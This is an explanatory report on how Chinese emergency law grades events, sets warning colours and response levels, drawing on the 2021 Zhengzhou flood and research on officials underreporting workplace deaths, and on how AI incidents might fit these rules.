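# Severity grades and colour-coded warnings in Chinese emergency plans, and how they could apply to AI events

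## Event grades, warning colours and response levels

Chinese officials use three separate scales to manage emergencies, which are easy to confuse because each has four steps running from worst to mildest. The event grade rates the severity of something that has happened as especially major (特别重大), major (重大), large (较大) or general (一般). The warning level rates the severity of a danger that officials expect, with red for the most severe, then orange, yellow and blue. The response level gives the size of the government's effort, from level I, the highest, down to level IV. For example, a city can be under a red rain warning and a level II flood response before anyone knows what grade of disaster the rain will cause, or whether it will cause one.

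The scales rest on two texts, the Emergency Response Law of 2007 and the National Overall Emergency Response Plan. The Standing Committee of China's legislature revised the law in June 2024, and the new version, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), took effect on 1 November of that year. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in February 2025, and Xinhua published its contents in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The plan governs how the central leadership handles especially major events and guides emergency work in the rest of the country. Neither text sets numerical thresholds for moving an event from one grade to the next.

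English readers will find the four grades under other names. The National Health Commission's *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2019), an English text of the 2007 law, calls them "especially serious, serious, relatively serious and common". The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), an English version of the revision, uses the same terms. The State Council's English website has used "extraordinarily serious" for the top grade. All of these translate the same Chinese terms. "Major" and "large" are closer to the Chinese, since the top three grades all contain the character for "big" (大). They also avoid confusion, because the English versions use "serious" for a different Chinese word (严重) in the test for whether something counts as an emergency. In those versions, an event of the "common" grade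 must still have caused or threatened "serious" harm.

### One flood on three scales

On 20 July 2021, the weather station in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, recorded 624.1 millimetres of rain, close to what the city normally gets in a year. The city's flood headquarters went directly from response level IV to level II at 11:00, then to level I, the highest, at 16:30, according to Zhengzhou Daily's *郑州全力以赴应对罕见特大暴雨汛情* (2021). The weather service had issued five red warnings before the city reached level I, the fifth at 16:01.

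State Council investigators later described the effects of the delay in a Zhengzhou Daily interview, *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022). In the four hilly county-level cities under Zhengzhou, more than 90 per cent of the deaths and disappearances occurred between 13:00 and 15:00, before the level I order. Officials had not stopped gatherings, classes or business in response to the red warnings. The investigators found that emergency action was clearly disconnected from the forecasts, and they recommended that governments set numerical conditions for issuing warnings and starting responses.

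The event grade came last. The investigators' finding that the flood was an especially major natural disaster became public in January 2022, six months after the rain. Across Henan, 398 people died or went missing, 380 of them in Zhengzhou, and direct losses reached 120.06 billion yuan. For part of those six months, any grade based on the reported number of victims would have relied on a false figure, because local officials concealed 139 of the dead and missing at various stages.

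### The legal definitions

Article 2 of the law defines an emergency as a natural disaster, accident, public health event or social security event that occurs suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and calls for emergency measures. Because the definition includes events that "may cause" such harm, a dam that is about to give way qualifies before anyone downstream is flooded.

Article 3 grades events by the degree of social harm, the extent of the impact and "other factors", unless another law, an administrative regulation or the State Council provides otherwise. It is not entirely clear whether harm that has not happened yet can count towards a grade. Both English translations have "the degree of social harm done", which would limit the grade to harm that has already happened, but the Chinese phrase (社会危害程度) means only "degree of social harm".

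The wording of Article 3 allows officials to consider potential harm, meaning harm that an event could still cause, when they grade an event, but does not require them to. A strict reader could argue that only realised harm counts, because the provisions on warnings and response levels refer to harm an event "may cause" and Article 3 omits those words. That argument would be stronger if the drafting were consistent, but Article 72, which is also about the response, drops the "may". Article 66 also requires officials, once a warning has been issued, to forecast the grade of an event that has not occurred.

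In practice, an event's grade depends on the standards for that kind of event. Under Article 3, the State Council or a department it designates writes these standards, and many of them grade events by deaths or financial losses. Departments write them at their own pace. In September 2026, nineteen years after the law was passed, the National Archives Administration issued its first national emergency plan for accidents to archives, which grades accidents by how many records they destroy. CCTV News' *《档案安全事故应急预案》出台 首次量化档案安全事故等级* (2026) reports that these grades had not been quantified before.

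A separate article, Article 63 of the 2024 text, covers warnings for natural disasters, accidents and public health events "that can be warned of". The warning level depends on three forward-looking criteria: how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it may cause. Section 3.2.2 of the plan repeats these criteria and the colours, and makes local governments at county level and above responsible for issuing the warnings or authorising someone else to do so. They do this when an event is about to occur or has become more likely. As with the grades, the State Council or a department it chooses sets the dividing lines between levels.

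Under Article 71, response levels depend on the nature and features of the event, the harm it may cause and the extent of its impact. Section 3.3.2 of the plan has nearly the same list for national responses, but without the word "may". More specialised plans set the precise conditions for each national level, and local governments set their own levels. "Level I" therefore means little unless the reader knows which government set it. The order in Zhengzhou at 16:30 committed the city to its highest level of response but did not activate a national one.

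| Scale | What it is about | Steps, highest first | Factors in the law | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event grade | An event and its harm | Especially major, major, large, general | Social harm, extent of impact, other factors | Law, Article 3; plan, section 1.3 |
| Warning level | A danger that officials expect | Red, orange, yellow, blue | Urgency, development, harm that may follow | Law, Article 63; plan, section 3.2.2 |
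| Response level | What government does | I, II, III, IV | Nature and features of the event, harm that may follow, extent of impact | Law, Article 71; plan, section 3.3.2 |

Section 1.3 of the plan makes the grading standards the basis for reporting an event and deciding how to handle it, so a higher grade normally brings a higher response level. But under section 3.2.2, officials must start a response at once when an event has occurred or when they judge that one is about to, so a response can begin before there is any event to grade. This step from expecting an event to starting a response is what failed in Zhengzhou, whether or not the drafters had that case in mind. The plan's rules on early reporting and on raising the response for extreme events also make the response depend less on harm already done.

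Under section 3.3.3, the preliminary assessment (初判), a provisional first judgement of an event's grade, determines who takes command. In principle, the provincial party committee and government command the response to especially major and major events, the city's to large ones, and the county's to general ones. An event that looks small in its first hours can therefore stay with a county that lacks the people and knowledge to deal with it, although a higher authority can step in when the local one cannot cope.

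The grade can also determine whether an organisation is fined. Under Article 96, an organisation whose neglect of precautions or failure to remove a known hazard results in an event of the large grade or above faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan and may be ordered to close. In especially grave cases, the fine can reach one million yuan. These provisions do not apply to general events.

### The four categories of event

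Section 1.3 of the plan gives examples of the four categories. Natural disasters include floods, droughts, storms, earthquakes, landslides and forest fires. Accidents (事故灾难, translated as "calamitous accidents" in the English versions of the law) include workplace and transport accidents, oil spills at sea, nuclear accidents and fires. This category also covers environmental incidents and incidents in network security, network data security and information security. Public health events are mainly epidemics, mass poisonings, outbreaks of animal disease and food or medicine safety failures.

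The fourth category, social security events (社会安全事件), covers crimes, terrorist attacks, mass protests and ethnic or religious incidents, together with financial and foreign-related emergencies that threaten the market or social stability. The English versions of the law call them "public security incidents", which avoids confusion with pensions.

The grades in Article 3 and the warning colours in Article 63 cover only natural disasters, accidents and public health events. Section 1.3 of the plan leaves the grading of the fourth group, social security events, to separate rules. When a social security event is imminent or has occurred, Article 69 requires local officials to report it to the next level up, but the article does not include a warning colour or a duty to warn the public. The response levels in Article 71, however, apply to emergencies in general, and Article 74 requires the government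 in charge to start a response as soon as a social security event occurs.

The way an AI event is classified affects which grading rules apply. A cyberattack carried out by an AI system would most naturally count as a network security incident, which the plan treats as a type of accident. The general grades and colours would then be available, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, would coordinate. If the same system caused a run on a bank, officials could well treat that as a financial emergency and grade it under the separate rules. Section 1.3 of the plan says that events of different types often overlap or trigger each other, and it calls for case-by-case analysis.

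### AI in the National Overall Plan

AI appears in the plan once. Section 3.2.1 has a long list of matters for governments to monitor, which starts with weather, hydrology and earthquakes, includes infectious disease and unusual financial movements, and ends with network data security and AI safety (人工智能安全, where 安全 covers both safety and security). The types of event in section 1.3 do not include AI. AI also appears once in the Emergency Response Law, in Article 56, but as a tool for emergency workers, alongside cloud computing and big data.

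The monitoring list includes AI safety as a field to watch, but does not mention "AI incidents". It also includes traffic conditions, objects in space and the distribution and movement of people. The movement of people is not a type of emergency, but governments watch it because trouble may show there first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) may therefore read too much into the list when it argues that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that the authorities are seriously considering AI risks on a catastrophic scale.

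A weaker version of the claim holds up well. The stated purpose of the monitoring is to catch early signs of possible emergencies and propose warnings, so whoever put AI safety on the list accepted that AI could cause an emergency. Evidence from outside the plan also supports Zhang and colleagues' view that Chinese policymakers take AI emergencies seriously, and the best of that evidence comes from China's top leaders.

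On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. In the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called on officials to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". Monitoring, warning and response are also stages of the Emergency Response Law. But this was one passage in a speech mostly about chips, research, talent and industry, and in Xinhua's summary Xi did not assign the work to a department or set any grades.

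An AI event, meaning an occurrence in which an AI system causes harm or creates a serious danger of it, must therefore fit under an existing heading. The existing wording allows this, because the lists in section 1.3 are open, introduced with "mainly include", and the test in Article 2 depends on suddenness, harm and the need for emergency measures, whatever the technology. However, the plan has no standard for distinguishing a large AI event from a major one.

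China has a scheme for grading AI risks, which is easy to confuse with the event grades. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out principles for this grading in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues describe the grading as based on application scenario, scale and level of intelligence. A system can have a risk grade even when nothing has gone wrong and officials have no reason to issue a warning or start a response.

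The missing standard has also become a diplomatic question. At a forum on 24 September 2026, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, welcomed an American proposal for a channel through which the United States and China would tell each other about AI accidents. He added that people in the field were still working out how serious an accident has to be before one country should notify another, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*.

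## How deaths, losses and affected area set the grade of an event

### The table for workplace accidents

The Emergency Response Law doesn't give the numbers used to grade workplace accidents. They are in the State Council's *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007), better known as Order 493. Article 3 grades an accident by the deaths, serious injuries and direct economic loss it caused.

| Event grade | Deaths | Serious injuries, including acute industrial poisoning | Direct economic loss (yuan) |
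|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to just under 100 million |
| Large | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to just under 50 million |
| General | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million |

The order took effect on 1 June 2007 and still seems to be in force. A Fujian government website carried the full text in April 2026 with no amendments marked, and the Ministry of Emergency Management cites it as a basis for its rules on accident fines, *生产安全事故罚款处罚规定* (2024). The ministry also still uses the top grade in its statistics. It counted 3,258 workplace accidents in the first quarter of 2026, none of them especially major, according to Xinhua's *China reports decline in workplace accidents in Q1* (2026). The yuan thresholds have not changed since 2007, so as prices rise, the loss of the same equipment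 brings an accident closer to a higher grade.

An accident only has to meet one of the criteria for a grade, because they are joined by "or". Suppose a factory fire kills 2 people and causes 60 million yuan of direct loss. The deaths alone would make it a general accident, but the loss makes it a major accident, two grades higher. Read literally, the fire also meets the definition of a general accident, since it killed fewer than three people, and Article 3 has no explicit rule that the higher grade applies. But if the higher grade didn't apply, the loss criterion would have almost no effect.

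However, each criterion is applied separately. An accident with 9 deaths, 49 serious injuries and 49 million yuan of losses is close to the limit on all three counts but is still only large. An accident with ten deaths is major even if it causes no other damage.

Order 493 applies to accidents during production or business that cause casualties or direct economic loss. It does not apply to pollution, nuclear facilities or defence research, which have their own rules. If an AI system controlling a factory robot killed three workers, officials could grade the accident from the table without asking anything about the AI.

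### Evacuations, water supplies and people in danger

Deaths and financial losses are a poor measure of some accidents. A chemical leak can force a town to evacuate for two days without seriously hurting anyone. Some emergency plans therefore have extra criteria, and the city of Xiamen lists many in an annex to its accident plan, *厦门市生产安全事故灾难应急预案* (2021). The annex uses the same bands as Order 493 for deaths and serious injuries, but counts missing people among the dead. It also adds the criteria below.

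| Event grade in Xiamen | People whose lives are in danger | People who need urgent evacuation | Homes without water or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100,000 or more | 50,000 or more, for at least 48 hours |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50,000 to 99,999 | 30,000 or more, for at least 24 hours |
| Large | 3 to 9 | 10,000 to 49,999 | No number |
| General | Fewer than 3 | 500 to 9,999 | Not listed |

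Xiamen also grades accidents by how long they close a main railway line and by how much of the power supply they cut off. Some criteria have no numerical threshold. For example, an accident that paralyses the whole city's payment and clearing systems is especially major, however long the outage lasts.

The first column of numbers matters most for AI events because it counts people who have not been hurt. If a gas leak traps 35 workers and rescuers bring them all out unharmed, the leak is still an especially major accident under Xiamen's plan. Under Order 493, it would be a general accident if losses stayed below 10 million yuan. Xiamen's plan assigns the investigation of especially major accidents to the State Council, but a city cannot give the State Council orders, so Order 493 would presumably determine who investigates. The leak could therefore have a lower grade after the rescue than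 during it.

Under the major grade only, Xiamen's annex also has a catch-all for accidents that nobody can quantify but that are serious in nature and have a major effect on social stability or the economy. An official in Xiamen could use it to grade an AI accident with no countable harm as major, but not as anything higher.

Geographical spread counts mainly when an accident crosses an administrative boundary. In Xiamen, an accident that affects more than one district, or more than one industry, calls for a level III response whatever the number of victims. The National Overall Plan requires the regions involved to respond jointly or puts the authority above them in command. Neither rule sets a threshold in square kilometres.

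Both tables above set event grades. Xiamen's plan sets response levels in a separate section, based on those grades. Level I is for an especially major accident that has happened or may happen, level II is for a major one, and so on down. Officials can therefore start a level I response to an accident that has not killed anyone if they think it could kill 30 people.

The national plan for pollution incidents is *国家突发环境事件应急预案*, issued by the General Office of the State Council in 2014. It also has four grades. Its definition of an incident includes damage to ecosystems and falls in environmental quality that endanger people's health and property, so pollution can count as an incident before anyone is ill. A replacement was out for comment when Shanghai's environment bureau wrote its notes on a new city plan in 2025. A July 2026 draft plan from the north-eastern city of Yichun still cited the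 national plan under its old name, which suggests that the replacement had not yet been issued.

### What follows from a grade

The preliminary grade determines who takes command under the National Overall Plan, while the grade under Order 493 determines how far up the event must be reported and who investigates it.

| Event grade | Where reports must reach | Who commands, in principle | Who investigates |
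|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | National regulators and the State Council | Province | State Council, or a department it authorises |
| Major | National regulators and the State Council | Province | Province |
| Large | Provincial regulators | City | City |
| General | City regulators | County | County |

A province normally commands the response to a major accident and then investigates it, so it may have to judge its own performance. If the toll rises from 29 deaths to 30, the accident becomes "especially major", and provincial leaders have much more to fear because the province keeps command but loses control of the investigation. Under section 3.4.2 of the National Overall Plan, the investigators of an especially major event establish its cause, its losses and who was responsible, and report to the party's Central Committee and the State Council. Their conclusions are the basis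 for compensation, rebuilding and punishment.

For a general accident without casualties, the county can ask the company that had the accident to investigate it. This is reasonable for a broken conveyor belt, but if the same rule applied to an AI system that had done something dangerous and not yet hurt anyone, the developer could end up as the only investigator. Article 44 offers a way to avoid this. If an accident without casualties has a very bad effect on society (社会影响恶劣), the State Council or a local government can decide that it needs an investigation under the order, though the article does not give it a higher grade.

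The grade also affects the fine. Under the order, a company responsible for a general accident pays 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, and one responsible for an especially major accident pays 2 million to 5 million. A company head who neglected safety duties is fined 30 per cent of the previous year's income for a general accident and 80 per cent for an especially major one. Other laws can override these amounts.

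Under the 2007 rules, people at the site of an accident must tell the head of the company immediately. The head then has one hour to tell the county regulator, and each level of government has two hours to tell the next. News of a major accident that goes through the county, city and province could therefore take seven hours to reach the national regulator without anyone missing a deadline. Officials can skip levels when necessary, and Xiamen has cut some of these deadlines to 15 minutes. Even so, seven hours would be very slow for an attack that spreads between computers in minutes.

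### When the toll rises

The first grade given to an accident can turn out to be too low, because injured people may die in hospital and rescuers may find more bodies. Article 13 of Order 493 requires officials and companies to report any change in the number of casualties within 30 days of the accident, or within 7 days for road accidents and fires. If the new number raises the grade, Article 20 allows the higher level of government to set up its own investigation.

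Suppose a mine collapse kills nine people and the city starts to investigate it as a large accident. If one of the injured dies on day 20, the toll rises to ten, the accident becomes major and the province can take over. If the same person dies on day 31, the death falls outside the period for regrading and the accident stays large. The province could still step in, because a higher government can investigate a lower one's accident whenever it thinks this is necessary.

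The regrading rule in Article 20 covers only changes in casualties. Companies and officials must also report other new facts, presumably including a much larger loss, but the order has no equivalent procedure for moving an investigation to a higher level when losses grow. This could be a problem for accidents whose costs emerge slowly. For example, customers may still be discovering damage from a fault in widely used software well after day 30.

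The rules do require officials to consider future harm when they report. Under Article 12, an accident report must include the casualties the accident may cause as well as those it has already caused. Section 3.3.1 of the National Overall Plan goes further and requires officials to report an event at once if it may develop into a major or especially major one, regardless of the grading standards. A county official who knows of one death and has good reason to fear fifty must therefore report immediately. But these rules only govern reporting, and the event could keep its low grade after it is reported.

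### Why governments count, and what goes wrong

One advantage of grading by death toll is that families, hospitals and journalists can all check the number. Officials can also grade an accident without understanding the machinery that caused it. Three confirmed deaths mean that the report must reach the province and that the city should take command. If officials had to estimate how bad the accident might have been, they could argue for days, and a county that wanted to keep control of the case could always produce an optimistic estimate. Xiamen's column for people in danger has this weakness, since two honest officials could disagree about whether 25 or 35 workers were at risk.

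Counts arrive late, as they did after the Zhengzhou flood, and they depend on what officials decide to include. China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* attributes part of the fall in China's workplace deaths between 2015 and 2016 to a change in method, when the statistics began to leave out "non-production accidents". The exact method is still unclear.

Thresholds also give people a reason to change the numbers. An extra death in the middle of a band makes little difference to the officials involved, but one that crosses a threshold brings in a higher level of government and heavier penalties. The best-known evidence of how Chinese officials behave near a threshold comes from a policy on annual totals.

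In 2004 China began giving its provinces "death ceilings", yearly limits on workplace deaths. The economist Raymond Fisman explained the system in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association. The central government took a national target for reducing deaths and divided it among the provinces. If a province's ceiling was 1,300 deaths, its leaders could expect no harm to their careers at 1,300 but would probably miss out on promotion at 1,301.

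Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results in a 2017 paper. They collected quarterly figures on workplace deaths in each province for 2005 to 2012 by hand from the *People's Daily*, and asked the national work safety regulator for unpublished data, according to the *Online Appendix* to a later study by Guoer Liu (2023). They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio of 1 meant the province had just met its target.

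Many provinces' year-end totals were exactly at their target or slightly below it, and the number of provinces dropped sharply just above it. If officials had simply reported what happened, the totals should have been spread fairly smoothly on both sides of the target. The break did not appear in the data at the end of the third quarter, only in the year-end totals, which counted for promotion.

Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent over the period, roughly what the provinces needed to meet their targets. Some of the fall may have been real. A province near its ceiling in November could shut its most dangerous mines until January, which would save lives and keep the total below the ceiling. But it would be difficult for so many provinces to meet their targets so precisely through safety work alone. Fisman claimed only that officials had found some way to adjust the figures, not that deaths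 had gone unreported. He compared this with reports that Chicago police had reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

Liu, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, later studied the same policy in *Where Are the Missing Dead?* (2023). The paper uses records of 13,350 individual accidents between July 2000 and December 2005 to compare provinces affected by the death cap with a control group, before and after the cap was introduced. This fills two gaps in Fisman and Wang's data, which began only after the cap was in place and did not distinguish between sectors.

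Liu found that the cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8 per cent and reported accidents by 29.4 per cent. The whole decline came from sectors where rival officials could not easily observe each other's accidents. Road deaths, which are harder to hide, showed no clear change. Liu takes this as a sign of misreporting, reasoning that officials competing for promotion report more honestly when their rivals can see what happened.

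The result supports Fisman and Wang's suspicion, but the incentive to cheat seems to matter much less when others can check. Another possible explanation is that safety really did improve more in factories than on roads, since a provincial leader can order a factory to install better equipment but has less control over truck drivers. In the appendix, Liu's results are weaker when the data is broken down by month, and some estimates are no longer statistically significant, possibly because many months have missing data.

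Neither study directly tests event grades, because a death ceiling applies to a province's total for the year, while the thresholds in Order 493 apply to a single accident. Liu's appendix comes closest, as it looks separately at accidents with two deaths and with three. If officials had been recording three deaths as two, the number of accidents with two deaths should have risen, but it did not. In the version with the most controls, accidents with three deaths fell by about 44 per cent. The estimate for accidents with two deaths also showed a fall, but it was too uncertain to count as a finding. These data end before Order 493 existed, so they cannot show how officials reacted to its thresholds.

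In *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, Yang, Krul and Sims (2022) collected 180 cases of accidents being covered up at Chinese coal mines, using official documents, court records and news reports. The cover-ups occurred at large, legal mines as well as small ones, and involved mine owners, local officials and sometimes the victims' families. Penalties for hiding accidents had become heavier, but the authorities rarely imposed them. Because the collection contains only cover-ups that were discovered, it cannot be used to estimate how common successful ones are.

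Yang and colleagues argue that the grading system can make senior officials tolerate or even demand false reports. As the toll crosses each threshold, officials at a higher level become answerable for the accident, so they have the same reason as their subordinates to want a lower toll reported. The rule is supposed to bring in a more independent authority, but it also gives that authority's subordinates a reason to keep it out.

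A false death count could change an accident's grade and who investigates it. In July 2005 a gas explosion at the Jiajiabao mine killed 36 miners. With the approval of two senior county officials, the owner moved 17 of the bodies to Inner Mongolia and hid them there, which left 19. Under the table that the State Council adopted two years later, the explosion would have been an especially major accident with 36 deaths but only a major one with 19, and the province would have investigated a major accident itself.

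Concealment of deaths continued after Order 493 took effect. In July 2008, an explosion at the Lijiawa mine killed 34 miners and a rescuer. Mine officials helped move the bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan to keep quiet. The accident stayed secret for 85 days, almost two months past the 30-day limit for reporting changes in the toll.

Fisman chose workplace deaths partly because they are hard to manipulate, since there is a body to count. He concluded that if officials adjust even these figures, people should worry more about measures that are easier to change. For an AI event, such measures might be the number of users affected or the amount of data leaked, and often only the company that operates the system will have the records.

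## How a warning colour is chosen and what it sets in motion

### From monitoring to publication

Articles 58 to 70 of the Emergency Response Law set out a warning procedure that is supposed to run before there are any deaths or other losses to count. Officials have it for decisions that a death toll can't inform, such as deciding at night whether schools should open in the morning.

Choosing a warning colour begins with monitoring. Governments at county level and above must set up, equip and staff monitoring points for natural disasters, accidents and public health events. Anyone who notices something abnormal that could lead to an emergency must also report it immediately, and counties must have full-time or part-time "information reporters" in neighbourhood committees, village committees and other organisations.

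Under Article 62, local governments then use what they have learned to estimate how likely an event is and what it could do, consulting experts if necessary. If they think a major or especially major event is possible, they must immediately tell the next level of government up, the local garrison and any neighbouring areas that could be harmed. They therefore have to estimate an event's grade before it happens, even though many of the grading standards are based only on the number of deaths.

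The next step is to choose a colour. Article 63 lists urgency, trend and possible harm as the criteria but gives no rule for combining them. A flood that is certain to arrive within the hour but will only soak a few basements is more urgent than a slowly weakening dam above a city, but the dam could do far more harm. Officials have to check the standards for each kind of hazard to find out which gets the higher colour.

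Who approves a warning also varies. In Shanghai, forecasters decide. Under the city government's *上海市气象灾害预警信号发布与传播规定* (2026), weather stations issue, change and lift the signals for 13 kinds of weather hazard, and no one else may issue them. Under Shenzhen's *深圳市气象灾害预警信号发布规定* (2021), which covers 14 kinds, the weather bureau issues most signals alone but shares responsibility for geological hazard signals with the planning department and for forest fire signals with the emergency management department.

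A published warning must state the hazard, the warning level, the start time, the area that may be affected, what people should do and who issued it. Broadcasters, newspapers, internet companies and phone operators have to carry it free of charge. The National Overall Plan recommends using gongs, whistles and knocking on doors to alert people who may miss a text message, such as those in remote villages or asleep at night.

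The government that issued the warning must change the colour as the situation develops. It must lift the warning immediately, and end the measures that came with it, once the facts show that the event cannot happen or the danger has passed. Officials start a response if the event happens or they judge that it is about to.

The warning and the emergency response can overlap. At 21:45 on 17 July 2025, Shanghai's weather station issued a blue rainstorm warning for the city centre and some suburbs, forecasting more than 35 millimetres of rain an hour. The flood headquarters started a level IV response at the same time, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai just issued a blue rainstorm warning signal* (2025). Half an hour later, the forecast rose to more than 50 millimetres an hour and the station changed the warning to yellow, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai Central Meteorological Observatory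 has updated the heavy rain blue warning signal* (2025).

### Two sets of measures for four colours

There are four colours, but the law has only two sets of measures to go with them.

| Warning level | What local governments must do |
|---|---|
| Blue or yellow (Article 66) | Activate the emergency plan. Step up monitoring and collect reports. Have experts keep assessing how likely the event is, how far it could reach and what grade it could be. Publish forecasts regularly. Warn people who may be harmed, and give them safety advice and a number to call. |
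| Orange or red (Article 67) | All of the above, plus one or more of these: put rescue teams on standby; bring in supplies and prepare shelters; guard important sites; keep transport, power, water and communications running; publish advice on specific precautions; evacuate people and move important property; close or restrict places exposed to the danger, and limit public activities that could make the harm worse; take other protective measures provided for in law. |

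Blue and yellow warnings mostly require officials to gather and share information. Orange and red warnings add physical preparation and, if officials choose, restrictions on the public. Officials have a lot of freedom because Article 67 requires only "one or more" of the measures it lists. For example, a mayor could meet the minimum under a red warning by putting rescue teams on standby, while leaving every school, office and metro line open.

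The National Overall Plan has a longer list of restrictions, including staggering working hours and suspending classes, business, production and transport. Officials can use these "when necessary", and the plan does not reserve them for a particular colour.

Weather signals come with their own, more specific advice. The national red rainstorm signal includes advice to stop gatherings, classes and business, which Chinese officials call the "three suspensions". But the weather bureau can't order these suspensions. According to Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021), the government has to do that, usually through its flood headquarters, so a red warning doesn't force anything to close until another administrative procedure is complete.

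Some places have made that second step more predictable. A 2018 Beijing rule lets the city start its level I response when the weather service issues a red warning. Caixin found similar rules in Guangdong and Zhejiang, where typhoons are common.

### Millimetres of rain and expected grades

Rainstorm signals depend on how much rain falls in a given period. A blue signal means more than 50 millimetres within 12 hours, according to the text that QWeather (2025), a weather data service, attached to a warning from Chongqing. A red signal means 100 millimetres or more within 3 hours, according to *2021 年中國河南省鄭州洪災探討* (林, 許 and colleagues, 2021), a study of the Zhengzhou flood from Taiwan's disaster-reduction centre. These thresholds average about 4 millimetres an hour for blue and 33 for red. Yellow and orange come in between.

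Both signals also apply if that much rain has already fallen and more may follow. A forecaster who missed the start of a storm can still use rain gauge readings to issue the right colour of warning, and anyone with their own gauge can check the colour afterwards.

Rainfall is only an indirect measure of harm, though. A hundred millimetres may do little in a district with good drains but drown people in an underpass a few streets away. Shenzhen Meteorological Bureau's *深圳市气象灾害风险预警工作指引（2026年版）* (2026) therefore sets thresholds for each subdistrict. The flood risk begins at 45 millimetres in an hour in Futian subdistrict, where the guide lists the underpass likely to flood, and at 65 in nearby Huaqiangbei. Because Shenzhen gets heavy rain every year, it can check these thresholds against actual damage. It did so with the 2025 storms and changed some of them.

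The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates industry, telecoms and radio, chooses colours differently in its emergency plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2024). The plan applies when data is leaked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained or used. The colour matches the grade of incident that could follow: red for especially major, orange for major, yellow for large and blue for general. To choose the colour, officials consider how urgent the risk is, how it is developing, how much data is involved, what else it could affect and the real-world harm.

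This ties the warning directly to the harm that people care about, and it works for dangers that instruments can't measure as they measure rainfall. The drawback is that "could happen" covers almost any probability, and the plan sets no minimum. Suppose a flaw in a telecoms company's software exposes a database so big that a leak would be an especially major incident, but an attacker has only a one per cent chance of finding the flaw. Read literally, the plan calls for a red warning, though an official who gives more weight to urgency might choose blue.

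MIIT also has more senior bodies decide on the more serious colours. Provincial regulators can issue yellow and blue warnings for their own area and sector. The ministry's data security working mechanism, which its cybersecurity bureau runs day to day, must get approval from the ministry's leading group for network security before issuing a red or orange warning. A red warning also goes to the office of the national data security coordination mechanism.

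In Shanghai, by contrast, the weather station can issue a red signal itself. MIIT may want senior officials to approve its top two colours because a false alarm could cause panic or show attackers where to look. But this means the most urgent warnings need the most approvals, and the plan sets no deadline for approval, although it sets deadlines in minutes for reporting incidents that have already happened.

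The measures are lighter than those in Article 67. After a yellow or blue warning, regulators tell the companies concerned to monitor the risk and report on it, and have experts analyse it. After a red or orange warning, staff must stay on duty, experts help draw up a response, and technical support teams check their tools and stand by. None of these measures is an order to disconnect a system or stop processing data, but the warning notice must include precautions and a deadline for dealing with the risk.

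### Zhengzhou's five red warnings

The Zhengzhou flood of July 2021 is the best-documented case of timely warnings followed by a late response. 林 and colleagues list the time of each warning. Zhengzhou Daily reported the times of the response, and the State Council investigators gave the same time for the level I response.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 21:59 | First red warning |
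| 20 July, 06:02 | Second red warning |
| 09:08 | Third red warning |
| 11:00 | City raises its flood response from level IV to level II |
| 11:50 | Fourth red warning |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | More than 90 per cent of the deaths and disappearances in the four hilly county-level cities |
| 16:01 | Fifth red warning |
| 16:30 | City raises its response to level I |

The city started its highest response, level I, 18 and a half hours after the first red warning. The weather service had already issued three red warnings by the time the city raised its response from the lowest level at 11:00. Some accounts, including Caixin's, put the level I order at 17:00. Caixin relied on the city government's social media account, and 17:00 may be when the city announced the order.

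The city's notices help explain the delay. At 11:00 the flood headquarters cited fast-rising rivers and reservoirs above their flood limits as its reasons for level II. At 16:30 it cited dangerous rivers, deep water in the streets and continuing rain. Officials were mainly responding to water they could see. The investigators also told Xinhua, in an interview reprinted by Zhengzhou Daily, that the city had no effective system for basing its flood response on weather forecasts.

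Caixin could not find a Zhengzhou rule linking a red warning to a level I response. The city did have a rule requiring level I when a reservoir was in serious danger, but it did not follow it. On the morning of 20 July, water was leaking through the Changzhuang dam in 13 places, and at 10:30 the headquarters began an emergency release. The investigators found that the city should have gone to level I because of the reservoir. A clear trigger in the rules would therefore have helped, but it might not have been enough with these officials in charge.

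The investigators largely blamed the city's leaders, who believed that rain in northern China would never be that heavy and that the main risks were the Yellow River and the reservoirs. During the worst hours, no city leader was in the command centre. Several had gone out to trouble spots, but some turned up at the same place and others got stuck on the road.

Even the level I order did not immediately shut down the metro. Floodwater broke in at about 18:00, an hour and a half after the order, and the whole system did not shut down until ten minutes later. Fourteen people died on Line 5. According to Caixin, a metro safety official told the newspaper Southern Weekly that the company needed the city's approval to suspend services. The Jingguang North Road tunnel, where six people drowned, closed at 16:16, when water was already pouring in, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’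 Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*.

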